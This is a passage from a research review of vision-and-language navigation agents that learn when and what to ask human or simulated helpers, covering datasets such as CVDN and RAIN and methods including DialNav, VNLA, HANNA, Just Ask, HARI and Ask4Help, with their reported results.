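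| Dataset | What the helper sees | Knows the navigator's position | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDN | The navigator's view and the next five steps | Yes | 2,050 |
| Talk the Walk | A map of landmarks with the target | No | Over 10,000 |
| RobotSlang | A fixed overhead picture of the maze, without the robot, and a photograph of the next object | No | 169 |
| RAIN | The whole house, a list of its rooms, and the shortest route from any spot the helper selects | No | 2,231 |

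In Talk the Walk, the map covers 16 street corners and marks landmarks only by type, such as bank, bar or theatre. People reached the target in 76.74% of the tasks they finished, with up to three guesses allowed, but their individual messages gave little information about the navigator's location. A model given one human message picked the navigator's corner 16% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. With five messages, it was right only 20% of the time.

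De Vries and colleagues also calculated that an ideal reasoner would identify the navigator's current corner about 35% of the time from the landmarks there, and 92% of the time from three moves and the landmarks seen along the way. People often gave neither kind of information. One navigator standing next to a bar reported "a field of some type", which was no use to a helper whose map showed a bar. A navigator should be much easier to locate if it describes its recent path using landmarks on the helper's map.

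RobotSlang used three target objects in sequence and let both people write at any time. Dialogues were long, averaging 28 messages. In a sample of 34 dialogues, more than a quarter contained a mistake and its repair, about twice the share in CVDN. In 15%, the helper had to ask again where the robot was. In about 10%, helpers left the route to the person driving. People who later read the opening messages could locate the robot to within 0.45 metres on average, in a maze of 2.5 by 2 metres.

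The first navigation model for RobotSlang performed poorly. It ended 3.4 metres of walking distance from the target on average, compared with 4.3 metres for a model that never moved, and it almost never stopped at the object. Banerjee and colleagues write in the abstract that the model can control a physical robot, but they tested it only in a simulated replay of the mazes.

RAIN is the easiest to compare with CVDN because 1,401 of its search tasks come from CVDN. Questions average 28 words in RAIN and roughly 11 in CVDN. In a hand-checked sample of 100 episodes, the navigator described the surroundings in 97% of first exchanges and 74% of later ones. One navigator reported a living room with a greyish-blue fireplace. The helper replied that several rooms had one and asked for more detail, then identified the room once the navigator mentioned a long white couch with five small chairs beside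 it.

Answers in RAIN are also longer, at 42 words, but pairs needed only 1.9 exchanges on average. Han and colleagues attribute this to the effort of locating the navigator, which gives the helper a reason to explain as much of the route as possible at once. Navigators passed through 26.0 viewpoints on average, while the shortest route had 17.4. These figures are almost the same as in CVDN, so human helpers could apparently make up for not seeing the navigator. The comparison is rough, though, because RAIN participants had practised beforehand and Han and colleagues discarded episodes longer than 22 minutes.

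### DialNav: where the full loop breaks

Han and colleagues built the DialNav task on RAIN. Trained models play both the navigator and the helper, and must complete the whole loop of asking, answering and moving. At each step, one module decides whether the navigator should ask for help. If so, a second writes a question from the current view. On the helper's side, a third estimates the navigator's position from that question, and a fourth describes the route from the estimated position to the goal. A fifth moves the navigator, using this description and the dialogue so far.

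Success rates show how much the dialogue contributed:

| Houses | No dialogue | Dialogue | Dialogue, helper told the true position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 18.2% | 27.0% | 31.4% |
| Unseen, validation | 15.4% | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Unseen, test | 12.7% | 11.9% | 17.3% |

Asking for help improved performance in familiar houses but slightly reduced it in new ones, where a robot would need help most. In the test houses, the navigator with dialogue took 15 steps instead of 23 and passed through the goal room less often. The navigator without dialogue passed through the goal room in 29% of episodes but usually failed to stop there.

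Errors in localisation account for much of the failure. Han and colleagues first tested the locating module on questions written by people. In the test houses, its average error was 15.3 metres, and it came within 3 metres of the true position 23% of the time. A random guess in this test is wrong by 21.5 metres. In the full loop, where a model wrote the questions, the error rose to 22.9 metres. The two tests use different positions, but the helper in the loop seems to have had no useful estimate of the navigator's position. Its directions then began in the wrong part of the house.

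Knowing the true position raised success in the test houses to only 17.3%, so the other modules also cause many of the failures. When Han and colleagues gave the moving module the last answer from a human helper, it covered an average of 12.4 of the 25.2 metres to the goal. Part of that shortfall arises because human answers often describe only the next part of the route.

More fluent language did not make the agent much more successful. Han and colleagues replaced the question writer with LLaVA, a general vision-language model. Fluency, as scored by a language model, rose from 4.7 to 9.0 out of 10, but success in familiar houses rose only from 27.0% to 27.3%. Using the language model Llama to write the answers lowered success to 22.2%, although its answers were also more fluent.

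Han and colleagues compared three asking policies. The first asks at fixed intervals, the second asks whenever confidence in the next move falls below a threshold, and the third learns when to ask from when people asked in RAIN. With fixed intervals, the number of questions was only weakly linked to success. With the other two policies, more questions brought more success, but the benefit levelled off after about three exchanges for the learned policy and four for the threshold policy. They suggest that the module that moves the agent cannot make much use of further answers.

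### More data and human partners

The RAIN recordings cost about 7,500 dollars, which limits how many can be made. To get more dialogues, Han, Jung and colleagues generated 238,000 artificial episodes in *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026). For each episode, they joined two to four routes from older datasets, using descriptions of the scene where the routes met as questions and the existing route instructions as answers. A language model then rewrote the result as a conversation.

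The extra data alone helped only modestly. A model that follows a recorded dialogue receives each answer where the person asked for it, but in use it drifts off the recorded path and the recorded answer no longer fits. The new training method keeps the model on the recorded path part of the time, so the answers stay valid. It also lets the model follow its own choices from every point where a question occurred, and trains it to take the shortest way to the goal from wherever it ends up. With the data, this method and a better locating module, success rose from 30.8% to 58.2% in familiar houses and from 14.5% to 29.1% in new ones.

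The navigator also asked more questions in new houses, 11.1 per episode instead of 5.6, while people in RAIN asked fewer than two. It still asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed 0.9, so the training made it better at using help but didn't teach it when a question is worth asking.

Han and colleagues also paired their models with people. In new houses, human navigators guided by the improved helper model succeeded in 44% of episodes, up from 14% with the earlier model. When human helpers guided the improved navigator model, success rose only from 14% to 20%. So a competent human helper could not make up for a navigator that was poor at describing its surroundings or following directions. The people found neither model very helpful in new houses, rating the helper about 2.5 out of 5 and the navigator about 2.2.

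### What finished dialogues leave out

In a recorded dialogue, a person has already decided when to ask for help. A model trained to continue from that point can become very good at following answers without learning to recognise that it is lost. A separate module can learn to ask at the moments when people asked, as the learned policy in DialNav does, but the situations that confused people may not be the ones that confuse the agent.

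A model may be confused by quite different things than people are, an objection that Just Ask also raises. People know that a bathroom often adjoins a bedroom, and they can tell a mirror from a doorway. They don't stop to ask in such places, so the recordings contain no questions there, even if a model would go wrong. A person may also ask for help at a junction that a model handles easily. A policy that copies when people ask could therefore ask needlessly and still miss the places where it needs help.

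The recordings also make help look easier to get and more reliable than it usually is. The helpers had agreed to take part and had nothing else to do. CVDN excluded workers whose partners rated them below 4 out of 5 on average, and the published Talk the Walk dialogues are all successful. A navigator trained on such data encounters few helpers who are busy, careless or wrong, so it has little chance to learn when it would be better to keep searching alone.

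## Simulation experiments: agents taught by example when to request help

Recorded dialogues show when people ask for help, but a model may get lost in different places. Examples can also come from a simulator, where a program with the full map follows the navigator, compares each step with the true route, and labels the moment "ask" or "do not ask". The navigator learns to reproduce these labels without seeing the map. This is a form of imitation learning, and the program is the teacher. The teacher is present only during training, while the helper answers requests during and after training.

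Let $s$ be the full situation, including the map and the goal, and $o$ what the navigator perceives. The teacher computes its label $a^*(s)$ from the full situation, and training adjusts the asking policy $\pi_{\text{ask}}$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \pi_{\text{ask}}\big(a^*(s)\mid o\big)$$

The loss is small when the navigator assigns a high probability to the teacher's label. That label depends on $s$, but the policy receives only $o$, so the navigator can learn to ask for help when lost only if being lost is at least partly detectable from its images, its history or its uncertainty about which action to take.

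Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning* uses demonstrations because a route planner inside the simulator can supply labels automatically, and because learning from demonstrations can take far fewer attempts than learning from reward. Other systems learn from reward, including the one in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), which used 134 recorded episodes with human operators.

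### VNLA: at most three requests

Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) built an early example, VNLA, on the graph simulator used for Room-to-Room (*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*). The navigator is given an object and a room, as in "find a towel in the kitchen". It has no map and doesn't know its position. It succeeds if it stops within 2 metres of a suitable object.

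In one run, the navigator starts in a bathroom with two towels in front of it. It ignores them, leaves, gets lost and signals for help. The helper replies, "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". The navigator follows this, asks once more and finds the kitchen towel. It can only signal for help, not word a question, and the helper converts the next four correct actions into a phrase from a fixed script.

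Nguyen and colleagues assumed that more requests could only raise success, so a navigator trained for success alone would ask all the time. They therefore set a budget of requests:

$$B=\frac{\tau T}{k}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, $k$ is the number of actions in each answer, and $\tau$ is the share of steps that help may cover. The experiments used $k=4$, $\tau=0.4$ and at most 25 steps per episode. The longest episodes have a budget of 2.5 requests, which the simulator rounds up or down at random, so no navigator gets more than three. In tests, $T$ is slightly above the average number of actions on training routes between the same two types of room, so a navigator can run out of steps on an unusually long route without making a mistake.

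The teacher applies five rules:

| Ask if the navigator | Requires the true route or goal |
|---|---|
| is more than 8 metres off the shortest path | Yes |
| gives its possible actions nearly equal probabilities | No |
| has stayed at the same viewpoint for nine steps | No |
| has at least as many requests left as steps | No |
| is at the goal but would most likely walk on | Yes |

The fourth rule uses up leftover requests at the end of an episode, so the labels don't encourage the navigator to ask for help less often than its budget allows.

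At every step, the navigator computes tentative probabilities for its next action. A separate network uses these, the image and the remaining budget to decide whether to ask for help. If it asks, the simulator puts the helper's words in front of the original request, and the navigator recomputes the probabilities.

Nguyen and colleagues call help given in words an indirect intervention, because it changes the information the navigator acts on but doesn't move the navigator. They compare it to telling a driverless car to stop instead of taking the wheel. Indirect help makes training harder. Suppose the helper says "turn left, go forward" and the navigator turns right. Going forward would now take it the wrong way. But if the teacher labels the best action from the new position as correct, the navigator may learn to ignore the helper.

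To avoid this conflict, training moves the navigator along the correct path for four actions after each request and otherwise lets it follow its own choices. The words and the labels then always agree, but the navigator never practises recovering from advice it has misread. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this gap between training and use.

### Getting help mattered more than timing it

Nguyen and colleagues compared five asking policies, using the same policy in training and testing. The figures are success rates:

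| Asking policy | Houses seen in training | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Spend all requests at the start | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| Ask at random steps | 43.0% | 25.1% |
| Learned from the teacher | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| Follow the teacher's rules directly | 52.3% | 35.0% |

In new houses, asking for help at random raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, and learning when to ask raised it by another 9. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from having help at all. Microsoft describes the gain from learned timing as an improvement of about 38 percent, which is correct relative to the 25.1% success rate for random asking.

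The learned policy almost matched the teacher's rules, so the labels were evidently easy to reproduce. A test in the appendix suggests the teacher may not have needed the map. With only the three rules that don't use the true route or goal, success in new houses was 35.5%, slightly above the 34.5% with all five. With only the two rules that do use them, success was 8.8% at best, and 5.6% with the 8-metre limit from the main experiment, which is less than with no help.

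A navigator could apply the three useful rules itself, without learning from a teacher. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the other two failed because the navigator had memorised the training houses. Late in training it rarely strayed from the path, so it had few examples of being lost to learn from. They expect these two rules to be more useful with a larger set of buildings.

The navigator had little trouble following the scripted advice. Its success rate in new houses was 34.6% when the helper also steered it directly, almost the same as with words alone. The simulator also gave the navigator some help it had not requested. If the next point on the shortest path lay within 30 degrees of the centre of the view, "forward" took the navigator there, even if another viewpoint was closer to the centre. All the success rates in the table include this advantage.

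### HANNA: helpers who know only some routes

VNLA's helper was always available and could give directions from anywhere. *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) replaced it with simulated helpers at certain places in the house. A navigator can ask for help only within 2 metres of a helper, and each helper can describe only some of the routes that start from its location.

In one example, a navigator looking for a mug gets lost near a bathroom and reaches a helper. The helper chooses the known route that passes closest to a mug and the best point to leave that route. It gives the navigator an instruction for the route and an image of the view from that point. When the navigator judges that its own view matches the image, it leaves the route and resumes searching. It also receives an image of the view at a nearby goal, which makes the rest of the search easier.

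HANNA's replies are instructions that people wrote for Room-to-Room, though the survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* describes them as the output of a neural network. People wrote them, so they are more varied than VNLA's scripted replies. But the simulator can only replay them, so a helper can't respond to a follow-up question.

Collecting an instruction for every possible journey would be expensive. A house in HANNA has 125 locations on average, which gives 15,500 ordered pairs of start and destination. Nguyen and Daumé prove that $2N\log_2 N$ instructions are enough for $N$ locations if the navigator can combine instructions and follows each one perfectly. For 125 locations, that is about 1,740 instructions.

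In the proof, the locations form a tree. From each location, people write directions to the places that are 1, 2, 4, 8, etc. steps closer to the root, and back again. Any journey can then go up the tree to a shared branching point and down to the destination in a small number of jumps. The experiments used far fewer instructions, about 211 routes per house, and did not arrange them this way.

### Labels that look ahead

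HANNA sets no fixed limit on the number of requests. Its teacher gives the label "ask" only if the navigator hasn't already asked at its current location and at least one of these is true: the navigator gets no closer to its target in the rest of the episode, or it is uncertain and its preferred move is wrong.

The first condition depends on what the navigator does next, so the teacher waits until the episode ends, then labels all the steps at once. These labels fit the individual navigator better than a rule about distance from the path. A navigator that takes a wrong turn but later recovers by itself doesn't count as lost because of that turn alone. The navigator learns to predict which conditions apply as well as to decide whether to ask.

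Nguyen and Daumé also wanted to stop the navigator from making the same mistake repeatedly. They added a second term to the loss for its movements:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nav}}=-\log\pi(a^*\mid o)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\log\pi(a\mid o)$$

Here $\pi$ is the navigator's movement policy, $a^*$ is the correct move, and $A$ is the set of wrong moves the navigator has already made at the same place under the same instruction. Reducing the second term makes those moves less probable, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect. The network also has a memory that compares the current situation with nearly identical earlier ones, which lets it detect that it is going in circles.

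### Better timing, badly read directions

The figures below come from a repeat evaluation, which Nguyen and Daumé recommend using for comparisons. In the original evaluation, which gave 47% in new houses, the navigator's behaviour depended partly on which other episodes the computer was processing at the same time.

| Asking policy | Success, seen houses | Requests per task | Success, new houses | Requests per task |
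|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 17.2% | 0 | 8.1% | 0 |
| Ask at random | 78.4% | 4.1 | 36.0% | 6.6 |
| Ask about every five steps | 86.6% | 3.5 | 33.6% | 7.1 |
| Learned | 86.7% | 2.7 | 45.4% | 4.4 |
| Learned, with advice followed perfectly | 90.2% | 2.4 | 79.0% | 3.0 |

In familiar houses, agents that learned when to ask made fewer requests than agents that asked every five steps, but succeeded almost no more often. In new houses, their success rate was 9 percentage points higher than that of agents that asked at random, with a third fewer requests. Nguyen and Daumé halved the penalty for repeated mistakes for the simple asking policies, because training collapsed with the full penalty. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, but the learned policy still reached 41.9% success with no penalty at all, so its advantage doesn't depend on this difference.

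A much larger loss came from misreading the advice. When the simulator carried out each piece of advice without error, success in new houses rose by 34 points. VNLA's scripted commands caused almost no such loss. Human-written directions are evidently much harder to follow, and an agent that asks at the right moment may still fail to follow the advice it gets.

The words still helped, mainly in new houses, where success was 45.4% with images and words but 29.9% with images alone. In familiar houses, where the navigator could remember what places looked like, the words added only 2.4 points.

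Nguyen and Daumé also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the penalty for repeated mistakes, 40% of help requests in new houses came at places the navigator had already visited during the same task, compared with 11% with the penalty. Without the training to predict the conditions for asking, success in new validation houses barely changed, but requests rose from 4.5 to 8.1 per task. In familiar houses, success fell from 86% to 70%.

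The navigator's main weakness was that it often failed to detect when it was lost, or when it was uncertain and wrong. When it predicted the first condition, it was right 77% of the time in new houses, and when it predicted the second, it was right 87% of the time. But it detected fewer than half of the steps at which each condition held, so it would often fail to ask for help when it was lost.

Nguyen and Daumé found that better navigation could make this problem worse. As the navigator improves in its training houses, it gets lost less often, so the asking policy has fewer examples of being lost to learn from. When the navigator gets lost again in new houses, the asking policy has had little training for that situation.

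### UNMuTe: a threshold learned from people

Later systems took their examples from CVDN's recorded dialogues between two people. *VISITRON* (2021) first trains a navigator, then freezes it and adds a small network that learns when to ask. *UNMuTe* (Rawal, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) bases the decision to ask on a single learned number.

Their navigator computes the entropy $H$ of its probabilities for the next location, which is high when it has no clear favourite. If $H$ exceeds a threshold $\hat\alpha$, the system produces a question and an answer, adds both to the navigator's input, and computes the probabilities again. The threshold comes from matching

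$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat\alpha-H}}$$

to the moments when people in CVDN asked a question. Training pushes $q$ towards 1 at those moments and towards 0 elsewhere, so the threshold settles at a level of uncertainty that best separates the two.

A single language model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, writes both the question and the answer. It writes the question from the current image. For the answer, it also receives up to 20 images from further along the shortest path to the goal. The system therefore still depends on an oracle, but one that supplies images instead of words. A robot in an unfamiliar building would not have these images, and without them the model could only guess the way.

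When Rawal and colleagues removed the images of the route ahead, the answers' score for similarity to human answers fell from 0.179 to 0.111. They didn't report how the navigator performed with these poorer answers or without any dialogue, so their experiment doesn't show how much the dialogue helped.

They did compare the learned threshold with asking at fixed intervals, in houses the system had not seen:

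| When UNMuTe asks | Goal progress (metres) | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold | 13.35 | 7.31% | 5.39% |
| Every 4 steps | 12.68 | 5.00% | 3.62% |
| Every 5 steps | 13.13 | 9.62% | 7.73% |
| Every 6 steps | 12.31 | 5.77% | 4.81% |

Rawal and colleagues emphasise goal progress, where the learned threshold leads by 22 centimetres, but asking every five steps gave more successes and a better SPL. The percentages are consistent with a test of 260 episodes, which would mean 25 successes for asking every five steps and 19 for the learned threshold. That difference is too small to show that either policy is better. A fixed threshold of 0.9 also had a success rate of 9.62%, the same as asking every five steps. Success varied just as much with the number of extra learned inputs in front of the target's name, a setting unrelated to asking. These results give little reason to prefer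 a learned threshold to a regular interval.

### A helper who is never wrong

The VNLA, HANNA and UNMuTe experiments did not test a mistaken helper. VNLA's helper always describes the next four correct actions. In HANNA, an agent that follows the advice correctly is certain to end up closer to the goal. UNMuTe generates its answers from pictures of the correct route. The asking policies also have no input that indicates how reliable the helper is. As the two-door example showed, a less accurate helper is worth asking less often, but a policy that learned from these labels would keep asking just as often.

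The labels also don't account for the burden on the helper. Nguyen and Daumé's proof that their teacher gives the best labels covers the case where the navigator will make no progress whether or not it asks. They write that the label doesn't matter in this case. That is true if answering requests takes no effort, but if a person has to answer, "do not ask" is clearly better. The labels mark moments when the navigator is in trouble, but a question is worth somebody's time in only some of them.

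By 2026, researchers had replaced most parts of these designs. DialNav's helper can be wrong about where the navigator is. Sheng and colleagues built a navigator that decides for itself when and what to ask. *VLNVerse* (2025) reports that a navigator with no training for the task also succeeded much more often when it could question an oracle.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) directly studies the unsolved problem of teaching an agent to recognise trouble that it rarely meets in training. The researcher who led the work on VNLA is a co-author. The agent masters its training tasks alone and then faces unfamiliar ones, where it can hand control to an expert at any step and take it back later. Instead of having a fixed budget, the agent loses a set amount from its score for each step under the expert's control.

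The expert isn't available during training, so Danesh and colleagues simulate asking it for help. They train a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks, so that it still fails at many of the training tasks, and use the fully trained agent as the expert. They can then compare policies for when to ask for help before the real test, although they need to know roughly how badly the agent will do on the new tasks.

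Danesh and colleagues tried 23 methods in 19 environments, including simple grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks, but none built from photographs of houses. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a near-optimal policy that had trained with the expert on the test tasks. They decided against using human decisions as the standard, because people find it hard to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help. The same difficulty would affect any rules that people write by hand for a teacher to follow.

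## Simulation experiments: agents that learn from reward when and what to ask

Reinforcement learning can account for the burden on the helper, which a teacher's labels leave out. A program trained this way tries out actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually favours the actions that led to high total reward. The designer adds asking to the navigator's possible actions and attaches a small penalty to it. Nobody has to label the moments when the navigator should have asked. The navigator learns to ask more often in the kinds of situations where questions bring enough extra success to outweigh the penalty, and to ask rarely in others.

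A well-trained navigator asks when

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{ask}]-c>\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{move}]$$

where $R$ is the reward it collects in the rest of the episode, leaving out the price $c$ of this question. The two-door case used the same comparison, but here the navigator learns both sides from experience instead of calculating them. Suppose reaching the goal earns 2 and failing earns -2, so that a failure costs 4. A question with a price of 0.1 then pays if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. At a price of 0.5 it has to raise it by more than 12.5.

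The idea appeared earlier in research on text dialogue. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016), a program that answers a teacher's questions may first ask one question of its own, but it loses reward if it does. The penalty represents how much asking tries the patience of the teacher, or of the users who would later talk to the program.

### Just Ask: a simple rule and a trained policy

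*Just Ask* (Chi, Eric and colleagues, 2019) uses reward to train a navigator to ask for help as it follows the route instructions of Room-to-Room. One instruction mentions "the bed" when the navigator could enter more than one bedroom. The navigator can ask only what to do next, so it decides only when to ask. An oracle answers with the next step on the shortest path.

Chi and colleagues compared two asking policies. The simpler one is a rule that needs no training, so a designer can add it to a finished navigator. If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the navigator's two most likely actions, it asks whenever

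$$p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}<\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, the navigator asks for help when its two best options have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, but not when they have 0.45 and 0.15. A threshold on the best option's probability alone would give the same result in both cases.

For the other policy, "ask" is an extra action, and the navigator learns from reward when to use it. It earns 2 for stopping within 3 metres of the goal and -2 for stopping elsewhere, and each question costs between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the training run. Because the final reward comes late, training also scores every move with two further terms:

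$$\text{DIS}_t=d(v_t,v_n)-d(v_{t+1},v_n),\qquad \text{DEV}_t=-d(v_{t+1},g_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the navigator's position at step $t$, $v_n$ is the goal, $d$ is distance, and $g_t$ is the point on the described route nearest to $v_t$. The first term rewards getting closer to the goal, and the second penalises straying from the described route. A 2-metre step along the route gains 2 on the first term and loses 2 on the second, while a 2-metre step straight back loses 4 in total. Chi and colleagues report that without the second term the navigator asks at every step, even though each question is penalised. They think a navigator that keeps to the route meets fewer ambiguous places.

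| When the navigator asks | Success, familiar houses | Questions per task | Success, new houses | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 |
| Gap below 0.1 | 61.4% | 0.58 | 56.2% | 0.56 |
| Gap below 0.2 | 69.3% | 1.00 | 63.3% | 0.96 |
| Gap below 0.3 | 75.9% | 1.34 | 69.5% | 1.33 |
| Gap below 0.4 | 82.2% | 1.67 | 75.6% | 1.68 |
| Gap below 0.5 | 85.4% | 1.95 | 80.7% | 1.99 |
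| Trained, price 0.1 | 79.0% | 1.25 | 73.2% | 1.92 |
| Trained, price 0.2 | 69.0% | 0.84 | 71.0% | 1.59 |
| Trained, price 0.3 | 70.4% | 0.74 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| Trained, price 0.4 | 63.2% | 0.38 | 59.8% | 0.85 |
| Trained, price 0.5 | 59.0% | 0.06 | 49.4% | 0.15 |

According to the abstract, asking about one question yields a gain of at least 15%. The untrained rule achieves this in new houses, where it raises success by 16 percentage points with 0.96 questions, but in familiar houses it raises success by 14 points with one question.

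In the table, the trained policy does better than the rule in familiar houses but worse in new ones, although Chi and colleagues call the two roughly equal at the same share of questions. In familiar houses, the trained policy reaches 79.0% success with 1.25 questions, compared with 75.9% and 1.34 questions for the rule. In new houses, the rule reaches 80.7% with 1.99 questions, compared with 73.2% and 1.92 questions for the trained policy.

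The rule asks questions about as often in new houses as in familiar ones, although the navigator on its own fails more often in new ones. The gap between the navigator's two best options apparently doesn't shrink much in new houses. The trained policy does ask more there. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it asks 1.92 questions in new houses and 1.25 in familiar ones.

### A user who points the wrong way

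Chi and colleagues also tested a user who makes mistakes. With probability $C$ the user names a wrong direction, and directions close to the right one are more likely:

$$P(i)\propto e^{-|\theta_i-\theta^*|}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the angle of the correct step and $\theta_i$ that of a wrong one. Such a user might point to the next door along, but rarely to the one behind the navigator. These are the results in new houses:

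| User's error rate | Rule (gap below 0.5): success | Questions | Trained (price 0.1): success | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 1.92 |
| 10% | 74.3% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 68.8% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.69 |
| 30% | 61.9% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 3.55 |
| 40% | 56.2% | 1.94 | 72.2% | 4.44 |

The rule's success rate falls by about six points for every ten points of error in the answers, because it asks at the same points however bad the answers are. The trained policy keeps its success rate by asking more than twice as often. In the two-door case, a less accurate helper was worth asking less, but a navigator on a long route can often correct a wrong step later, and the penalty for another question is only 0.1. With a larger penalty, the policy might well have stopped asking the user.

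Chi and colleagues say the navigator adapts dynamically to the noise, but they don't say whether they trained it separately for each error rate. If they did, the result shows that designers can train a navigator for a user whose error rate they already know. A navigator that can detect by itself that its user is unreliable would be more useful.

The trained navigator also kept asking in similar situations. Chi and colleagues therefore let it ask questions while following 1,500 instructions in 11 new houses, trained it further on the routes it had taken, and tested it without questions on the other 849 instructions. It succeeded on 55.4% of them. An earlier method that practised on the same number of machine-written instructions reached 50.4%, and the original navigator had reached 47.1% on the full set. When the test could include practised routes with new wording, success was 64.9%. The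 practice would have required about 2,900 answers, or roughly 260 per house, which is a lot for one household to provide.

### Choosing between three kinds of request

Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021), in *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, let the navigator choose what to ask. Their system, HARI, can request a description of its surroundings, a description of the goal, or a subgoal, which is an easier destination on the way. In their example, a navigator looking for a rice cooker asks about the goal and learns that the cooker is in the kitchen, next to a sink. It doesn't recognise the room it is in, so it asks and learns it is in the living room, next to a couch. Later it gets stuck and asks for a subgoal, and the assistant sends it to a statue in the hallway. When it judges that it has reached the statue, it resumes the search for the cooker.

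HARI learns when and what to ask from reward instead of by copying people, because people seldom need to ask what is next to them. Its movement policy was trained earlier to imitate shortest paths and stays fixed. A second policy decides at each step whether to move, make one of the three requests or declare the goal reached. Each move or request carries a penalty of 0.01, and stopping in the wrong place carries a penalty equal to the number of steps left to the goal. A request therefore increases the expected reward if it brings the final stop closer to the goal by more than a hundredth of a step on average.

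HARI's navigator works with lists of rooms and objects instead of camera images. The movement policy first learned from detailed lists. The navigator then got lists that left out the rarer objects and the name of its current room, to imitate the weaker perception of a robot in a real home. Asking about the surroundings or the goal restores the detail. A subgoal lies about halfway to the goal and at most three viewpoints away.

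| Requests | Familiar house, new starting room | Familiar house, new kind of object | New house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Goal once, surroundings at every step | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| As many as the trained policy, randomly timed | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| Trained policy | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| Trained with an assistant who gives a random kind of answer | 81.1% | 71.2% | 16.1% |
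| Trained policy, with every subgoal reached | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

In new houses, the trained policy scored 16.8 points higher than an agent without help. Help at random moments accounted for 9.7 of those points and better timing for the other 7.1, a split similar to VNLA's. Choosing the kind of request mattered less, since a policy whose assistant ignored that choice scored only 3.7 points lower.

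The trained policy made about five requests per task. It asked about the goal once, at the first step, and asked about its surroundings less often as the episode went on. Most requests for subgoals came midway through the episode, after the agent had tried to reach the goal directly. VNLA's navigator, which Nguyen and colleagues trained on a teacher's labels, made more than half of its requests in the first fifth of the steps.

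Most of the remaining failures came from the movement policy, as the last row of the table shows. With a policy that always reached its subgoals, success in new houses would have been 92.6% instead of 19.8%. Misread directions similarly limited success in HANNA.

Training from reward also failed to find the best policy. In a familiar house with a new starting room, asking about the surroundings at every step raised success to 97.8%, 12 points above the trained policy's rate. The penalties for these requests totaled about 0.12 per task. The trained policy lost at least that much reward per task through its additional failures, and it was also penalized for its own requests. Under the penalties HARI set, it should therefore have asked more often.

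A test with subgoals supports the same conclusion. In the validation houses, the success rate from a new starting room was 92.2% when HARI could not request subgoals, 86.9% when it could, and 83.2% when it could also request subgoals of subgoals. A navigator can ignore an option, so adding one should not lower its success rate. Nguyen and colleagues think the part of the network that predicts future costs underestimated those that follow a subgoal request. In new houses, where the navigator most needed this help, the success rate rose across the same three conditions, from 12.5% to 21.6% to 33.5%.

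Another test varied the penalty for each move and each request for help, always keeping the two equal. At a penalty of 0.5, the navigator stopped at the first step and failed every task. Because the two penalties changed together, the test doesn't show how the navigator would behave if only the penalty for requests increased.

HARI's assistant always knows where the navigator is, but in *Goal-oriented Vision-and-Dialog Navigation via Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2022), the robot must convey its location to a remote operator to get useful directions. One learned policy moves the robot and decides when to contact the operator. Another decides what to say, for instance which nearby objects to name. In both test houses, this robot learned faster than one with a fixed dialogue script. Both robots relied less on the operator after about 750,000 training frames, but they may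 simply have learned their way around, because they were trained and tested in the same house each time, with about four target objects.

### Ask4Help: handing over control

A robot can also defer by letting someone else steer. *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) starts with a trained navigator that searches homes for a category of object. Without changing the navigator, it adds a small network that decides whether the navigator or an expert takes the next step. The network takes as input the navigator's internal memory, which summarises what the navigator has seen so far. In training, the expert was a route planner with access to the true map.

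The penalties are 10 for failing, 1 for the first call to the expert in an episode, and 0.01 for each step the expert takes. Interrupting the expert therefore adds much more to the penalty than a few extra steps of help. A first call that lasts 20 steps adds a penalty of 1.2, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 12 percentage points.

Because people differ in how much they mind being disturbed, Singh and colleagues varied the penalty for failure between 1 and 30 during training and gave the network the current setting as an input. The user can then change the setting without retraining the network. With a failure penalty of 1, calling the expert is never worthwhile, because the call alone carries the same penalty. With a penalty of 30, the 20-step call is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points.

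The navigator alone succeeded in 52% of searches. Success rose by 16 points when the expert took 4% of the steps, and reached 86% when the expert took about 12%. To get above 90%, the expert had to take 41% of the steps when handovers happened at random, but only 17% when the trained network chose when to hand over.

The expert's share of steps understates the expert's work. At 86% success, the expert took 17 steps per episode and the navigator took 157. When Singh and colleagues replaced the navigator with one that moved at random, the expert did nearly everything and took 27 steps. The original navigator therefore saved the expert only about ten steps per episode, although it also spared her some interruptions. A navigator that wandered for longer before calling would reduce the expert's share further without saving any work.

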